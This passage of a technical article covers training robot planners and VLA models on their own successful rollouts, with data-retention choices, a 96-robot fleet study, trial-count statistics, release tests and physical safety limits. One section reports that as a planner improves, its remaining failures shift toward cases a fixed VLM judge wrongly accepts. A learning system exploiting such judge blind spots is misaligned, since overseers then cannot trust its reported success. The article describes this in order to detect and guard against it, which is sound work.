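| After round 1 | 75% | 63% |
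| After round 2 | 90% | 69% |
| After round 3 | 96% | 74% |

The old examples of plan B hold the planner back. This case has only one task, so the planner has no others to forget. When there are many tasks, keeping old examples can do more good than harm because they can help the planner retain the other tasks.

Grislain and colleagues tried both approaches in two versions of ORCHID. The main version keeps all the data, while a lighter one uses only the newest rollouts. After three rounds on CALVIN, the main version completed 4.28 tasks in a row on average. The lighter one completed 3.80, and its progress was levelling off. The two did about equally well on the ten block tasks, perhaps because there was less to forget. They also differ in their starting point and amount of training, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

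Three rounds of the main version take about 100 hours on eight H100 chips, and three rounds of the faster version take about seven. These estimates are based on the training schedule and speeds that Grislain and colleagues give.

RECAP restarts from the pre-trained model to avoid drift, the gradual, unintended change that can build up when each model is trained starting from the previous one. Amin and colleagues note that continuing from the previous model might also work. Their experiments ran for only one or two rounds, so they provide little evidence about drift over ten or twenty.

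| System | Training data in each round | Model that training starts from |
|---|---|---|
| ORCHID, main version | demonstrations and all successful rollouts | random parameters |
| ORCHID, cheaper version | newest successful rollouts | last model |
| RECAP | all data for the task, including failures | pre-trained model |
| Yu and colleagues' fleet | recent successful rollouts | last model, updated continuously |

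For a small language-model planner, keeping the data and restarting from the base model is probably the better default. The planner's examples are mostly text, so they take little storage. Restarting also makes mistakes easier to undo, because developers who find a false success in the training set can delete it before the next round. If they instead continue training the previous round's model, deleting the example doesn't remove its effect on the parameters.

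Developers can keep old data without giving every example the same weight. They can lower the weight of plan B once later rounds show that it works less often, while still keeping examples of rare scenes. They should also check whether a new controller has made old outcome labels obsolete. Without such adjustments, the balance of the data shifts as each round adds examples. In ORCHID, each round adds as many examples as there were demonstrations at the start, so demonstrations make up only a fifth of the data after four rounds.

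### Learning from 96 robots

Yu and colleagues ran the loop on up to 96 two-armed robots of the same model. They trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) for five tabletop tasks, so the study concerns motion, not task planning. Training on human demonstrations and corrections had already raised average success to 81%. During the loop, people supplied no further demonstrations or corrections, but operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

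The robots shared one model and sent their labelled attempts to the same servers. Successful attempts went into a shared store that discarded the oldest as it filled up. The model learned to copy movements only from these successes, and the failures determined which successes it trained on most.

After each failure, a program took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It then searched the successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches and added a second on either side of each. If one robot dropped the lid of a box, for example, training would draw more often on moments when other robots had placed the lid correctly. Each movement's weight *w* in the training data changed according to

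$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + m$$

where *m* is the share of the movement that falls within a matching stretch. Movements that kept matching failures gained weight, and the others faded.

Yu and colleagues argue for this method mathematically, using a simplified task with independent stages. In this task, the benefit of practising a stage is proportional to the square of its failure rate, so practising a stage that fails 30% of the time helps nine times as much as practising one that fails 10%. The result holds for one small update, not a whole training run.

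The table compares the model before and after the loop for the largest fleet on each task. Each figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
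| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Small fleets made the model worse at packing phones. It started at 79% and ended at 51% with four robots and 71% with eight, but 87% with sixteen. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets collect too few different successes to match their failures. Forgetting may also have contributed, because the shared store held none of the earlier demonstrations or corrections. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the study can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more attempts.

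Without the matching step, using 16 robots and equal weights for all successes, packing success ended at 64%, well below the starting model, so plain training on successful rollouts was harmful here. Success also varied with how often the robots received a new model. It was 75% with an update every 100 training steps, 87% with one every 500 and 80% with one every 1,500. Yu and colleagues give only one result per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

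A version of RECAP reached 75% on packing, but this comparison is not a fair test of the two learning methods. The RECAP version had one round of training and 458 new attempts, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in about seven hours of operation.

Failures could guide a task planner's training in a similar way. If plans often fail when a cupboard door is closed, training could draw more on successful plans from such scenes. Developers should first separate planning failures from execution failures. Otherwise, if the robot repeatedly drops cups, training could give more weight to steps that the planner already chooses correctly.

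### Fewer failures that are harder to detect

As a planner improves, its remaining failures may become harder for the judge to recognise. Guan and colleagues demonstrated this with the simulated tray task. In their main experiment, they used the simulator's true state to select successful attempts for training. A fixed VLM judge also viewed the final images, but its verdicts did not affect training.

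The researchers concentrated on "hovers", in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor at the end of the attempt.

| | Without training | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

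The third row describes only the hovers, while the fourth describes all attempts. Multiplying the second and third rows gives approximately the fourth:

$$0.159 \times 0.311 \approx 0.050, \qquad 0.018 \times 0.500 \approx 0.009$$

Hovers became about nine times rarer, while the judge became only 1.6 times as likely to mistakenly accept one, so the robot made fewer undetected errors.

The height of the cube explains why. The tray's rim is 2 cm above its floor, and the camera is low and in front of the tray. If the bottom of the cube is below the rim, the rim can hide the gap under the cube. The next table gives the counts from 10,000 attempts in each condition, pooled over 20 runs.

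| Bottom of the cube | Hovers without training | Accepted | Hovers with training | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the rim | 1,093 | 66 (6%) | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| Below the rim | 499 | 431 (86%) | 91 | 82 (90%) |

Within each row, the judge behaved almost the same in both conditions. Training removed a larger share of the high hovers than of the low ones, so the low ones went from about a third of all hovers to about half. If the judge had kept its old acceptance rate in each row, this new mixture would give an overall acceptance rate of 48%. Guan and colleagues call the change coverage shift.

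Part of the effect probably comes from the script, which uses the same height settings whether or not it opens the gripper. Training on successes favoured lower positions, which also lowered the cube in attempts where the gripper stayed closed. Refitting the script to all attempts, successful or not, already raised the judge's acceptance of hovers from 31% to 41%. The main result covers one judge, one task and one camera position, and a neural planner may behave differently.

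The experiment also shows how an old test set can give developers false confidence. The original test images for this judge and camera included only hovers above the rim, and the judge accepted none of them. In a later test with 160 hovers at each height, it again accepted none of those above the rim but 148 of those below it. Developers should therefore retest the judge on failures from each new planner and add near misses, such as a cup that is inside the dishwasher but still in the gripper.

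In an earlier run with the small VLM as judge, checking every accepted attempt with a second camera from another angle raised final success on the tray task from 75.6% to 94.0%. A stricter threshold sometimes made results worse. In one cube-stacking setting, a threshold of 0.995 kept only about a third of the true successes in the test images, and final success after training fell from 91% to 73%.

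### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old planner succeeds in 24 of 30 trials (80%) and the new one in 27 (90%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +28 percentage points. If both planners had a true success rate of 85%, chance would still produce a gap of at least three successes in more than a third of such tests, so the result doesn't establish that the new planner is better.

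For true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each planner needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. The value 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equally good planners to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 80% and 90%:

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(0.16+0.09)}{0.01} \approx 196$$

| True success rates | Trials per planner | Robot time for both, at 3 minutes per trial |
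|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | about 80 | 8 hours |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 | 20 hours |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 | 43 hours |
| 95% and 98% | about 585 | 59 hours |

Developers can save time by running both planners from the same starting scenes, because some scenes are hard for both. If the new planner alone succeeds in 12% of scenes and the old planner alone succeeds in 2%, about 110 scenes are enough to detect the 10-point difference in success rate.

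By these standards, the fleet clearly improved at packing phones, from 95 to 118 successes in 120 trials. The difference between training with 64 robots (114 successes) and 96 robots (118) could easily be chance. The number of test robots also matters. One of Yu and colleagues' models plugged in the charger in 43 of 60 trials on one test robot but only 28 of 60 on the other. More trials on the same two robots would not show how much success varies across a whole fleet.

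Repeated rounds of testing increase the chance of a false result. If developers test ten new planners, none of them any better or worse than the old one, and accept a 5% error rate each time, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference. Small losses can also accumulate. A test with 200 trials will usually miss a drop of two percentage points, but five such drops add up to ten points. Developers should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the current one.

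### A release test

The test should include tasks, homes and objects that developers have kept out of training. If developers keep changing the planner in response to the same test tasks, those tasks gradually become training material, so they need to replace some of them. The test should also keep the current tasks, to check whether the planner has forgotten how to do them.

The labels should come from a different source than the training judge. For physical robots, this usually means people who follow written rules and don't know which planner they are watching. Under Yu and colleagues' rules for the flower task, for example, an attempt fails if the robot moves the vase more than 2 cm or makes no progress for more than 8 seconds. Specific rules like these leave raters less room to become more lenient over time.

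The results should include counts by type of failure. Here is an invented example with 200 trials per planner:

| Outcome | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 160 | 178 |
| Wrong order or missing step | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong object | 4 | 12 |
| Execution failure | 17 | 5 |
| Breakage or spill | 1 | 1 |

The new planner clearly succeeds more often, but it also chooses the wrong object three times as often. Chance could only just explain the increase in wrong choices, so developers should watch the 12 recordings before deciding whether to release it. The success rate alone would have hidden this problem, as it did in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments. Developers should also record the time per task, because in RECAP's first round of box assembly the success rate rose while the number of boxes per hour fell.

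Rare accidents need separate treatment, because a test of 200 trials cannot establish that serious ones are rare enough. If a planner breaks nothing in those trials, its true breakage rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that does 20 tasks a day would break something about once every three or four days.

A new version should go to a few robots first, and developers should decide in advance what will make them withdraw it, such as two breakages in the first 100 tasks. If they withdraw it, they should restore a planner and controller that have been tested together. Grislain and colleagues' retrained planner did worse with the old controller than the original planner had, so restoring only the controller could make the robot perform worse than it did with either version.

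### Supervision and physical limits during data collection

Planners that are still learning need closer supervision than released ones. In the fleet study, operators watched the robots during training, when new models were deployed without a release test for each. This takes a lot of labour. The 96 robots completed 24 attempts per minute, so if labelling and resetting took one minute per attempt, 24 people would have had to work continuously.

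Operators can also take over before a serious accident. Amin and colleagues use such corrections to teach the robot to avoid catastrophic failures and recover from mistakes. But operators differ in skill. When six operators packed phones by remote control in Yu and colleagues' study, their individual success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. Developers should test operators on a task before treating every correction as a good example.

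Some limits should stay outside the learned planner, so that no round of training can weaken them. The controller can cap speed and force, and a fixed program can reject forbidden skills or ask a person to approve a step that the robot cannot undo. The planner also needs to explore some actions that it would otherwise never try, and developers can have it do this with plastic cups and without knives or hot liquids.

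Robots can also act on outdated commands. Yu and colleagues recorded 30 faults on 22 robots during the 96-robot run. When a robot's control program restarts, their system discards any movement the servers computed before the restart, because the arm may have moved since. A planner needs a similar check. After it chooses "place the cup in the dishwasher", someone may take the cup away, so the robot should look again before it moves.

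The log should record every emergency stop and every rescue. If operators delete the attempts they had to stop, a dangerous plan will appear safer than it is. If an operator catches a falling cup and the attempt ends well, labeling the attempt simply a "success" would train the next planner to repeat the step that nearly broke the cup.
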